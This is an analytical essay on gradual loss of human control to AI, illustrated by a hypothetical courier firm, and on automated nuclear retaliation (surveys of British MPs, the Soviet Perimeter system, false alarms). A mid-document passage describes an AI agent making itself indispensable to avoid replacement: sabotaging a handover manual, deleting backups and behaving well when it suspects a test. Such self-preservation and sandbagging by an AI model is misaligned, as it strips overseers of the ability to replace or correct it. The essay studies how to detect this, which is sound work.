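*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes published online, finds the economic part of this unconvincing. People might lose their wages, but some would still own companies and other assets. AI systems could invest for these owners, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. A few owners and officials would probably become extremely powerful while most people lost influence. Kaczynski had also considered this case, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large machines.

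The critic argues that the elite would also lose power only if the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what people want from them. If the systems were truthful and obedient, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would learn what was coming and have strong reasons to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned system might be an improvement on how people tend to make them.

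A defender of the paper could reply that legal ownership is different from control. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, as they did when medieval kings could spend the money, but the king now has almost no say in the matter. The example is of limited help, though, because kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through a gradual change that nobody noticed.

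The critic also thinks that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Jedlička (2026), a social scientist, similarly objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat society as a passive onlooker. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike over AI. Jedlička grants that the early machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he expects resistance to meet opposition. Workers and firms that earn their living from AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend it, as Colossus predicted people would out of self-interest.

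A slow process gives people more time to respond, but that time is worth much less if they lose their skills, money and political influence as fast as their dependence grows. The critic describes a version that he finds more plausible than he expected, in which people who distrust slightly misaligned AI use less of it and so become a shrinking minority with little say over what everyone else does.

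### How a courier firm loses the choice

A hypothetical courier firm can show how these pressures build on each other. It has 100 drivers who know their districts well. Each delivers 80 parcels a day, for a total of 8,000.

The firm buys software that plans the routes, and each driver can now deliver 100 parcels a day. The benefit is real, and nobody has tricked the firm. If the software breaks down, the drivers plan their own routes again and the firm still delivers 8,000 parcels.

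Over the next few years the drivers forget the streets, and new recruits never learn them. The firm throws out its district maps and does not replace the dispatcher who used to plan the rounds. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses navigation as one of its examples of this kind of loss. Each journey erodes the user's skill only slightly, and the total loss never becomes obvious. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found the effects named in its title, which supports this step for individuals. A firm can protect itself better than an individual can, by having a few people practise the old methods, but this firm does not.

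The delivery company then reorganises around the software. Since 80 drivers can now deliver 8,000 parcels, it lets the other 20 go. It sends drivers to a different district each day, loads the vans in the order the software specifies and starts selling one-hour delivery slots. If the software fails now, the drivers are in unfamiliar streets with parcels in an order that makes no sense to them.

| Stage | Drivers | Parcels per driver if the software fails | Parcels delivered that day |
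|---|---|---|---|
| Just after buying the software | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
| After the drivers forget the streets | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| After the firm reorganises | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |

The firm would now need 200 drivers to deliver 8,000 parcels without the software, twice as many as it had before buying it. This is a small example of Weizenbaum's argument, since the firm managed perfectly well without the software until it reorganized to suit it.

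Competition then removes the last way to give up the software. Suppose a delivery costs a firm $2 by the old method and $1.60 with the software, leaving aside the price of the software. Rival firms use similar software and charge $1.80. Even if the firm rehired and retrained its drivers and restored the old rounds perfectly, it would lose 20 cents on every parcel at that price. The firms could all go back to the old method together and charge a little over $2, but each would be tempted to bring the software back and undercut the others.

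Throughout this period, the firm's manager could cancel the software with one telephone call. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about organisations that rely on AI, which may keep both the legal right to stop a system and physical access to it but have no workable alternative. An inspector who checked only for a working off switch would miss this dependence.

### Dependence by accident and by design

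Nobody in the courier firm meant to make the software irreplaceable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents instead of one. But an AI system could also make itself indispensable on purpose. If Omohundro is right about the drive to keep running, this would be a way to act on it without drawing attention.

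People can come to rely on a system whether or not it plans to gain influence, so growing influence is poor evidence of a plan. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines a system that can only give advice. The system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, at a rate that depends on its answers. A long run of good answers could be enough. Developers who check before launch that no single answer can do much harm will miss this, because the user's trust changes afterwards.

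Even a system that encourages people to rely on it need not be planning anything. If developers reward a system whenever users come back, it may learn habits that bring them back without representing its own removal. Sometimes it is the company selling the system that intends the reliance. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes assistants that build up a long memory of their user's plans and preferences. A user who cannot take that memory to a competitor loses it by leaving. A company that blocks the transfer to keep its customers is using an old commercial tactic, and the assistant may have no part in it.

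Behaviour that changes when the system faces removal would be better evidence of a plan. Suppose the courier firm asks the AI agent that plans its routes to write a manual for human dispatchers. Testers could run the task 100 times with ordinary files and 100 times with files mentioning that the firm will retire the agent next month. If the agent left out essential steps in 5 of the ordinary runs and 40 of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

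An innocent explanation would remain, because the agent might have judged that a manual for a system about to be retired was not worth much effort. The testers could rule this out by also telling the agent that the dispatchers will use the manual to take over the work, which makes a good manual more valuable. If the agent still did worse, it would be hard to explain except as an attempt to avoid replacement. The case would be stronger if the agent also sacrificed some of its assigned goal, for instance by choosing slower routes that only it could coordinate, or by deleting backups that were no trouble to keep. Written reasoning that mentioned the replacement would also help, although such reasoning may not reflect what drives a system's choices.

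A clean result would be less informative, because an agent that suspected a test could write an excellent manual and wait, as Colossus did while the crews fitted their dummy triggers.

### Why some machines are easy to replace

The main objection to this account is that usefulness doesn't make machines permanent, since people replace useful tools all the time. Couriers gave up horses for vans and paper maps for satellite navigation, and every year firms change software suppliers.

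Butler's treatise answers this objection by saying that machines bear no malice towards people who destroy a whole race of them, provided that they create a better one. The couriers who gave up their horses still needed something to pull the load, and the courier firm might change its software supplier in a month and still be unable to deliver without routing software. The objection is a good one if a particular system has started to misbehave, because its owners may need only a competing product, but it is much weaker if the worry is that people can no longer do the work or make the decisions themselves.

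Even replacing one system with another can be hard. A railway company can buy new locomotives whenever it likes, but it cannot easily change its gauge, the distance between its rails, because its wagons have to run on other companies' tracks. Jedlička uses the gauge as an example of lock-in, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse, often because of coordination, money already spent and established routines rather than the choice's merits. Britain settled its "gauge war" by an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard.

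| | Replacement is easier when | Replacement is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A rival product or an older method still works | Nothing else can do the job |
| Fit with other systems | Few other things depend on its design | Many other things do, as with a railway gauge |
| Records | The owner can move them to a new system | They stay with the old supplier |
| Skills | Some people still practise the work | Nobody remembers how to do it |
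| The changeover | Old and new can run side by side | The service cannot stop, and only one can run at a time |
| Other users | One user can leave alone | Everyone has to leave together |

Owners can influence most of these conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. With those in place, relying on a machine may be sensible. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* similarly treats a person's preference for help as efficiency when they can still do without it and know what they are giving up.

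*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates the value of practice using a mathematical model of people who delegate work to AI. In the model, human skill suddenly collapses once AI capability passes a certain level, and a society that delegates for a decade then needs centuries of practice to recover. That recovery time comes from the model's assumptions and seems far too long for a trade like driving a delivery round, which new recruits once learned in months. The proposed remedy, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI, is more useful. When the AI in the model is highly capable, this preserves 92% more human capability than the model's baseline.

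The courier firm could have kept its drivers in practice by switching the software off one day a week, before they forgot the streets. Its drivers would have averaged 96 parcels a day instead of 100, and each delivery would have cost about $1.67. At a price of $1.80, the firm would still have made 13 cents a parcel, while rivals without practice days made 20. But if competition pushed the price down to $1.65, the firm would have had to give up its practice days or lose money, unless a law made every other firm hold them too.

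## Does giving up control make a threat more believable?

A government with a doomsday machine is supposed to gain a great deal from being unable to switch it off, because its enemies will then believe its threats. If Dr. Strangelove is right about this, people should fear an automated threat more than the same threat controlled by people, and should be less inclined to test it. An article in War on the Rocks quotes Schelling's version of this prediction, about a "little black box" that responds to an attack automatically. An enemy has less reason to test the owner's resolve if the response does not depend on it.

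People can come to depend on a machine too much to remove it, even if nobody fears automated threats. If people fear automated threats and human-controlled ones equally, governments gain little by deliberately making a machine impossible to remove. A machine that nobody can remove is then more likely to have become so because it was useful.

### Three surveys in Britain

Two American political scientists, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested Strangelove's claim on the British public and on Members of Parliament. Their scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, describe three threats that Putin might make:

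- **Ambiguous:** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russia's radars and satellites could detect it. He does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit and human-controlled:** He says that at the first sign of such an attack Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. He will make the final decision.
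- **Explicit and automated:** He makes the same threat, but Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detect the attack. A computer will make the final decision.

Everyone read the ambiguous threat first. Members of the public then read one of the explicit threats, while the MPs read both in random order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should join in defying the threat. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

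| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
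| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. But between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported defying Putin. A rise of 12 points matters most to someone who is close to changing their mind. In the invented doomsday machine example, the attacker held back once it thought retaliation was more than 40% likely, so a 12-point rise would stop it if its initial estimate was 30%, but not if it was 10%.

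The automated threat also provoked little extra backlash against Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz expected it to make people more supportive of military spending and more opposed to giving up Britain's nuclear weapons than the human-controlled threat did. They found neither effect, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people about as much as it could.

In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin, because a real system might well include an override. People still found the automated threat more believable, but they were no longer significantly less willing to defy it.

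The MPs come closest to the people who would have to decide, and they thought a nuclear launch about equally likely whether the threat was automated or human-controlled. The small sample probably doesn't explain this result, because the same MPs found the explicit human-controlled threat slightly more believable than the ambiguous one, and that difference was significant at under four points. The survey would very likely have detected a 12-point difference. Still, about nine points fewer MPs, or roughly ten people, supported defying the automated threat than the human-controlled one.

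Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. On a seven-point scale, the MPs moved 0.39 points towards backing down when Putin replaced his vague warning with an explicit threat under his own control. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points. Among the public in the first study, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the ambiguous threat to 56% after an explicit one. Some of these shifts may come from answering the same questions a second time, but they suggest that Putin could get most of the benefit from an explicit threat without automating it.

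### Fear of the threat and fear of the machine

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs would back down from a threat that they found no more believable. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and so chose caution. Or MPs may have thought they could blame a retreat on something unprecedented, and that voters would then forgive it more easily.

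The first explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because someone who went only by their best estimate would treat two risks of about 39% alike. The second is unrelated to whether MPs believed the threat. Either reaction would help a blackmailer, but Strangelove argued that the machine makes the threat "completely credible", and the MPs did not find it completely credible.

The public's fear of accidents raises another difficulty. Backing down is worthwhile only if it makes a nuclear attack less likely. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of an attack by 12.3 points if NATO fought, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points if NATO held back. On those figures, holding back gained no more safety from the computer than it did from Putin. The MPs' answers follow the same pattern:

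| | Chance of nuclear use if NATO fights | Chance of a mistaken launch if NATO holds back | Reduction from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled threat | 38.5% | 26.3% | 12.2 points |
| Automated threat | 39.1% | 28.2% | 10.9 points |

This comparison is rough because the question about mistakes left out the chance that Russia would deliberately attack NATO after NATO had held back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the blackmailer by frightening the target into giving in. That is possible, but a target that expects the machine to misfire anyway also has a reason to try to destroy it.

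Even a threat that everyone believes may not bring peace. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models playing opponents in simulated nuclear crises, found that the pairing with the highest mutual credibility, two copies of Anthropic's Claude, was among the quickest to escalate. That pairing reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and a knockout by the seventh. Each side treated the other's threats as genuine and responded by escalating. One pairing of language models is weak evidence about governments, but it does show that a side can believe a threat without yielding to it.

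The British surveys also tested a threat made to protect a conquest, whereas Strangelove's machine retaliates for a nuclear attack on its owner. People may find that kind of threat more believable even without automation. If so, automating it would add less credibility.

### Proving that nobody can stop it

The respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was switched on. A real government would struggle to find this out. The surveys can therefore show how people react to a machine they know to be real, but not whether a state could convince them that it had one.

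The wording also favored the automated threat, because Putin had issued an order in both versions but Russia had turned on a new system only in the automated one. Some of the 12 points may be a reaction to that extra step. A closer comparison would have had him take an equally concrete step while keeping control, such as moving warheads to their launchers.

A real government would have to prove that its machine will fire when an enemy crosses the line, and that nobody can stop it. It could demonstrate the firing with a dummy warhead, but proving that no override exists is much harder. A driver in a game of chicken can throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, but software engineers could show a rival one program and run another, replace the program the following night, or leave in a password that cancels the launch. A rival who suspects any of this would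 still have to guess whether the leader has the nerve to fire.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add that a government would be very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. They also argue that governments would be strongly tempted to bluff, because if automated threats work, a government can gain the advantage by claiming to have automated its weapons, without the danger of actually doing so.

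A rival may also doubt the threat because leaders do not like giving up control. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states prefer to keep the flexibility to avoid wars they do not want. According to a notice of the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, he finds that states rarely let computers start wars and that there are essentially no historical cases of brinkmanship winning concessions. Reiter accepts that a computer would solve the credibility problem in theory, since it is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". But if he is right about how states behave, a rival has less reason to believe a state that says it has given up control.

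Bluffing weakens the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that in a severe crisis one government in twenty would really switch on such a system and announce it, and that half of the others would pretend they had. Fewer than one announcement in ten would then be true. In the doomsday machine example, a rumour was enough to deter an attacker who thought there was at least a one in seven chance that the machine existed, so this announcement would not deter that attacker. If only a quarter of the others would bluff, just over one announcement in six would be true, which would be enough to deter the attacker.

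An announcement that weapons have been automated is more convincing if the government has something to lose by lying. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader who makes the claim publicly risks their reputation, and that a government caught bluffing will find it harder to persuade anyone next time. They also think people would more readily believe an autocrat who distrusts his own officers, or a country that is losing on the battlefield. But a losing country's claim is also open to doubt, because a government desperate enough to automate its weapons is desperate enough to lie about it.

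Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, made a loose threat of this kind in the summer of 2025, after criticising President Trump's ultimatum giving Russia ten days to end its war against Ukraine. According to Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025), Trump told Medvedev to "watch his words", and Medvedev responded by invoking the "Dead Hand", the Soviet-built system for nuclear retaliation. Trump then ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case the statements were "more than just that", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). The Kremlin's spokesman stressed that Putin's position was the definitive one.

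Trump did not back down, but the episode is a poor test of Strangelove's claim. Medvedev had no authority to launch anything, and he did not say that the system was on or what would set it off.

### Could anyone inspect the software?

Arms inspectors usually have something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no comparable method, because research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also finds no obvious precedent in nuclear arms control for checking software.

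One possible remedy is to build the checks into the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses using these "hardware-enabled mechanisms" to police AI development, since inspectors visiting a data centre would find no physical trace of forbidden computation. A launch system might use the same idea. A tamper-resistant chip could report a digital fingerprint of the program it was running, and any change to the program would change the fingerprint.

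The rival would still have to trust the chip, check that it controlled the missiles and make sure that nobody could cut the line between them. A fixed rule wired into a sealed circuit would be easier to check than a program that learns. But a rival who understood the rule would also know how to avoid triggering it, like the enemy who explodes four bombs because Kahn's machine waits for five. The owner could also expel the inspectors and open the box. The rival would then know that the commitment might have lapsed, but the owner would have its choice back.

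Attempts to ban automated launch face the same difficulty, because a state that cannot prove it has removed human control cannot easily prove it has kept it either. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a treaty, because breaking a formal public promise would harm a government more than ignoring an informal one.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

The best-known argument for automating American retaliation is that an attack could leave a president too little time to order it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists, made this argument in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which War on the Rocks published in 2019. Submarine-launched missiles could already reach the United States in about 15 minutes. Lowther and McGiffin feared that new hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles would leave a president with six minutes at most. The first missiles to land might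 also destroy the communications needed to order a response. An enemy that thought the United States could not respond in time might be tempted to strike.

They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to respond as it did and might agree to arms control.

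Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. It would act on its own assessment of the incoming missiles, so it would not have to wait for a nuclear explosion. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that a system could not learn nuclear war by practising it, the way a computer learns the board game Go.

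Strangelove wanted a machine because a surviving leader might be unwilling to retaliate, whereas they wanted one because the leader might be unable to. Their machine could have an off switch for a president who was alive and in contact, though six minutes would leave little time to reach it. So even if their proposal is sound, it does not justify irrevocable control.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, writes that Horowitz, one of the early critics, warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports. In one study, pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. But in a simulator they did believe it, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had not existed. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be false. Horowitz feared that a future officer in his position would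 defer to the computer, or that there would be no such officer. He also pointed out that no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train the system entirely on simulated data.

He doubted that the United States needed such speed in any case, because it can retaliate later if enough of its forces survive an attack. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike comes only after the first has landed. That is a good reason to want more warning, but automatic retaliation would not save the people hit by the first missiles either, unless it deterred the attack.

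O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the new weapons had not changed the balance. Russia's nuclear torpedo might destroy a port, but it could hardly reach a command centre in Nebraska, and submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also thought that an automated system would be least reliable when it mattered most. Before a war, an enemy has every reason to feed it false information, and once fighting starts, its sensors and communication lines are soon damaged. It would therefore lack the complete and accurate information that a computer has when it plays Go.

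O'Brien did see a use for automation in sorting intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. American commanders had been planning to invade Cuba during the crisis, and a program that matched the photographs in time could have warned them of the warheads. For the launch decision, he preferred cheaper measures that keep people in charge, such as mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters telling submarine commanders what to do if their government is gone.

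Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had misrepresented his proposal, since AI was only one of four options. He argued that these critics expected machines to be perfect but forgave people's mistakes from stress, bias and groupthink. He said that layers of safeguards had prevented nuclear accidents, and that an AI system would have them too. He also expected AI's limitations to shrink within a few years. Schwartz and Horowitz note that he and McGiffin have since repeated their call for a dead hand.

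Lowther was right to expect rapid progress, and it is fair to compare machines with fallible people. But even a more capable system cannot get data from a sensor that an enemy has destroyed. His layers of safeguards also take time, which he wanted to save. Automatic safeguards could be fast, but if they all relied on the same radar, one false signal could get past every layer. The critics have the better case as long as some American forces can survive an attack and either receive orders or carry orders with them. If that stopped being true, Lowther and McGiffin's problem would be much harder to dismiss.

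Professional opinion seems to be against giving computers this kind of control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), an American lieutenant general, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. He cites a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi.

### Evidence that would settle the question

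The most useful new survey would vary how sure people are that the machine exists, for example by telling different groups that intelligence agencies put the chance at 10%, 50% or 90%. If the extra fear disappeared at the confidence levels a real government could expect to reach, Strangelove's argument would fail in practice even if it held in theory. The survey could also include a threat in which Putin hands the decision to a junior officer, to test whether people react to the computer or simply to his loss of control.

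War games with serving officials would come closer to a real crisis. One team could choose whether to automate its weapons and whether to lie about it, while the other worked from incomplete intelligence. Researchers could then see how often automated threats won concessions or provoked an attack.

Government archives could provide better evidence than either. Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If records showed that American planners made this change because of Perimeter, then an automated threat would have altered a real adversary's plans. If the planners had other reasons, or doubted that the system would work, it would seem to have had little effect on them, as with the MPs, whose estimates hardly moved.

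## Have states ever handed over the decision to fire?

No government is known to have given a computer the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, let alone irrevocably. Armed forces do let machines fire on their own in narrow cases. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can shoot at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each burst, because nobody could react in time. The crew can still turn it off. The closest known nuclear system is Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" that Medvedev invoked in 2025.

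### How Perimeter worked

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from retired Soviet officers and designers, especially Colonel Valery Yarynich of the Strategic Rocket Forces. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich for Wired in 2009, described these steps:

1. In peacetime the system lies dormant. A senior official switches it on during a crisis.
2. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
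3. If it finds them, it checks whether its lines to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it assumes that people who can order a response are still alive, and shuts down.
4. If the lines are dead, it transfers the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers go ahead, special command missiles take off and radio launch orders to whatever weapons have survived.

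The command missiles replace the cables and radio masts that an attack would have destroyed. In *50 Years Later “Dr. Strangelove” Remains a Must-See Film*, Mason (2014) calls the system "partially automated" and uses the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* to date its test to November 1984.

Accounts differ on how much was automated. In Thompson's version, the machine checks the conditions and then hands over authority. In Hoffman's, the officers in the bunker themselves check whether the leadership gave permission in advance, whether contact is lost and whether nuclear weapons have exploded. Hoffman also reports that the Soviets considered and rejected a system with no people in it. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the rocket forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that the sensors could trigger a launch automatically.

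Korobushin may have been describing a design that never entered service, or a mode that others preferred not to discuss. Most detailed accounts include the officers, so those accounts are probably right, but no outsider has inspected the system.

It is also unclear how free the officers would have been to refuse. They would have been underground, cut off from their commanders, with instruments indicating that their country had been destroyed and instructions for what to do next. Some might still have refused, like the missile crews in *WarGames*, but the Soviet designers, unlike McKittrick, seem to have accepted that risk.

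### Why keep it secret?

Dr. Strangelove thought a secret doomsday machine was pointless. According to Mason, Yarynich made a similar argument to his superiors, telling them that hiding Perimeter from American leaders was irrational and inconsistent with deterrence theory. They kept it secret anyway, and Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it in the New York Times in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

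Habit may explain some of the secrecy around Perimeter, since the Soviet armed forces kept almost everything secret. An enemy who knew about the command missiles might also have found a way to destroy them or jam their signals. Yarynich gave Thompson another reason, that the system was partly meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after his death could wait to find out whether a warning was real before firing.

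On that view, the system could work without the Americans knowing about it. It would also make a mistaken launch less likely in the minutes after a false alarm, which is the opposite of the usual worry about automatic retaliation. But this benefit depends on leaders trusting the system and remembering to turn it on, and there is no public record of anyone doing so in a real crisis.

| | The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* | Perimeter, by most accounts |
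|---|---|---|
| When it is active | Always | After an official switches it on in a crisis |
| What sets it off | A nuclear explosion, or tampering | Signs of nuclear explosions together with loss of contact |
| Who makes the last decision | Nobody, because the computers follow stored rules | Officers in a bunker |
| What it does | Explodes bombs whose fallout kills everyone | Launches the surviving missiles |
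| Whether its owners can stop it | No | Yes, while they are alive and in contact |
| What the other side knew | Rumours, with an announcement due on Monday | Apparently very little until the 1990s |

Perimeter resembles the film's machine in its secrecy and its reliance on sensors, but it is a poor example of irrevocable control. Soviet leaders could cancel it at any time before their deaths, and it is meant to take over the decision to fire only when nobody is left to switch it off.

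In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it had been improved. Neither explained what had changed, and Russia has not published how the system works now or whether anyone is still in the bunker.

### American predelegation

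The United States dealt with the same danger, an attack that kills the leadership, by giving more people permission to fire. President Eisenhower approved predelegation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 his administration had written instructions allowing senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach the president in time. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement with some changes. The government declassified the main documents only decades later, so this threat was also largely hidden from the people it might have deterred.

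By most accounts, Perimeter also ends in predelegation, because it gives officers an authority they do not normally have. An American commander had to judge for himself whether Washington was out of reach, and he could be wrong, or could lie, as General Ripper does. The Soviet system restrained officers more on this point, because one who wanted to start a war would also have had to fool the sensors and cut the lines to Moscow.

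Mason thinks a real Ripper was a credible possibility until the United States fitted most of its nuclear weapons with coded locks later in the 1960s. Submarine missiles did not get such locks until the late 1990s. Mason also mentions General Douglas MacArthur, who sought permission in December 1950 to use atomic bombs against China. That example counts against his point, since MacArthur asked for authority and did not get it.

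Locks do not solve the problem. If only Washington holds the codes, destroying Washington disables the weapons. If commanders already have the codes, the locks do little to stop one who has gone mad. The United States does not disclose what it would do today if its leaders were dead.

### Did the arsenals add up to a doomsday machine?

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the early 1960s, argues that the United States and Russia each already have a doomsday machine. It is a system of people, electronics, plans, training and habits of command rather than a single device, and a warning or a crisis could set it in motion. Neither country needs to bury bombs at home, because the smoke from burning cities would block sunlight around the world and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter.

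He argues that nobody set out to build either machine. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, expected their war plan to kill about 600 million people. Their estimate left out the effects of smoke, which scientists first described in 1983. So for more than twenty years, governments maintained these forces without knowing that using them might kill most of humanity.

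Ellsberg's argument about consequences is serious, but it stretches Kahn's term "doomsday machine". Kahn's machine was supposed to deter because retaliation was certain. The arsenals Ellsberg describes would cause disaster only with what he calls "unknowable but possibly high probability", and a person could still stop the process at several points. A president, for example, can decide not to respond, which the doomsday machine's computer cannot do.

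The effects are also uncertain. How much smoke a nuclear war would produce, and how high it would rise, depends on which cities burned and how fiercely, and researchers have reached very different results even for a small war between India and Pakistan. Ellsberg writes that a fraction of today's arsenals would be enough to cause nuclear winter. His main remedy is to scrap the American land-based missiles, which leaders may feel they must fire quickly because an enemy could destroy them in their silos. That would remove a reason for haste. He claims it would also abolish the danger of nuclear winter, but if a fraction of the arsenals is enough, it would only reduce the danger, because the United States would keep hundreds of warheads on submarines and Russia would keep its own forces.

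Still, he points to an obstacle that a search for runaway computers would overlook. No vault or tamper trigger protects either country's machine, and he thinks that either country could physically dismantle its own within a year, but that politicians, officials and the arms industry would resist.

### Three kinds of false alarm

Ellsberg thinks an electronic false alarm is one of the most likely ways for a nuclear war to start. The best-documented false alarms happened in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

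| Date | What failed | What the system reported | How long it lasted | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system | A massive Soviet missile attack | About six minutes | Alerted missile crews and sent up fighters and the president's command aircraft, without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing |
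| 3 June 1980 | A computer chip that cost 46 cents | Changing numbers of missiles, at one point 2,200 | About three minutes, according to press reports | Bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Officers again found nothing on the sensors |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches | One American missile, then four more | Around 15 to 20 minutes before it was clear that nothing had landed | Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false |

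The 1980 fault recurred three days later, while engineers were trying to find it.

Popular accounts often exaggerate these episodes. Mason writes that the 1979 alarm "almost triggered nuclear Armageddon", and describes a 3 a.m. call telling Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were minutes away. But the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning in Washington. If the call took place as described, it better fits the 1980 alarm, which came in the middle of the night. In both cases, the officers on duty rejected the warning within minutes, and the president did not have to make a decision.

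Petrov's role is also easy to overstate, because he could not launch missiles. His job was to tell his superiors what the satellites showed, and they would have had to pass it on to the country's leaders. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in other accounts he telephoned them and reported a malfunction. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack, though they might have waited for the radars, as he did.

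Stanislav Petrov had good reasons for reporting the 1983 missile warning as a false alarm. He did not think the United States would start a war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted he was unsure. He later said that his colleagues on other shifts were professional soldiers, trained to obey, and that it was lucky he had been on duty.

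### What a machine would have done

Whether a computer with final authority would have started a war in 1979, 1980 or 1983 depends on what would have set it off.

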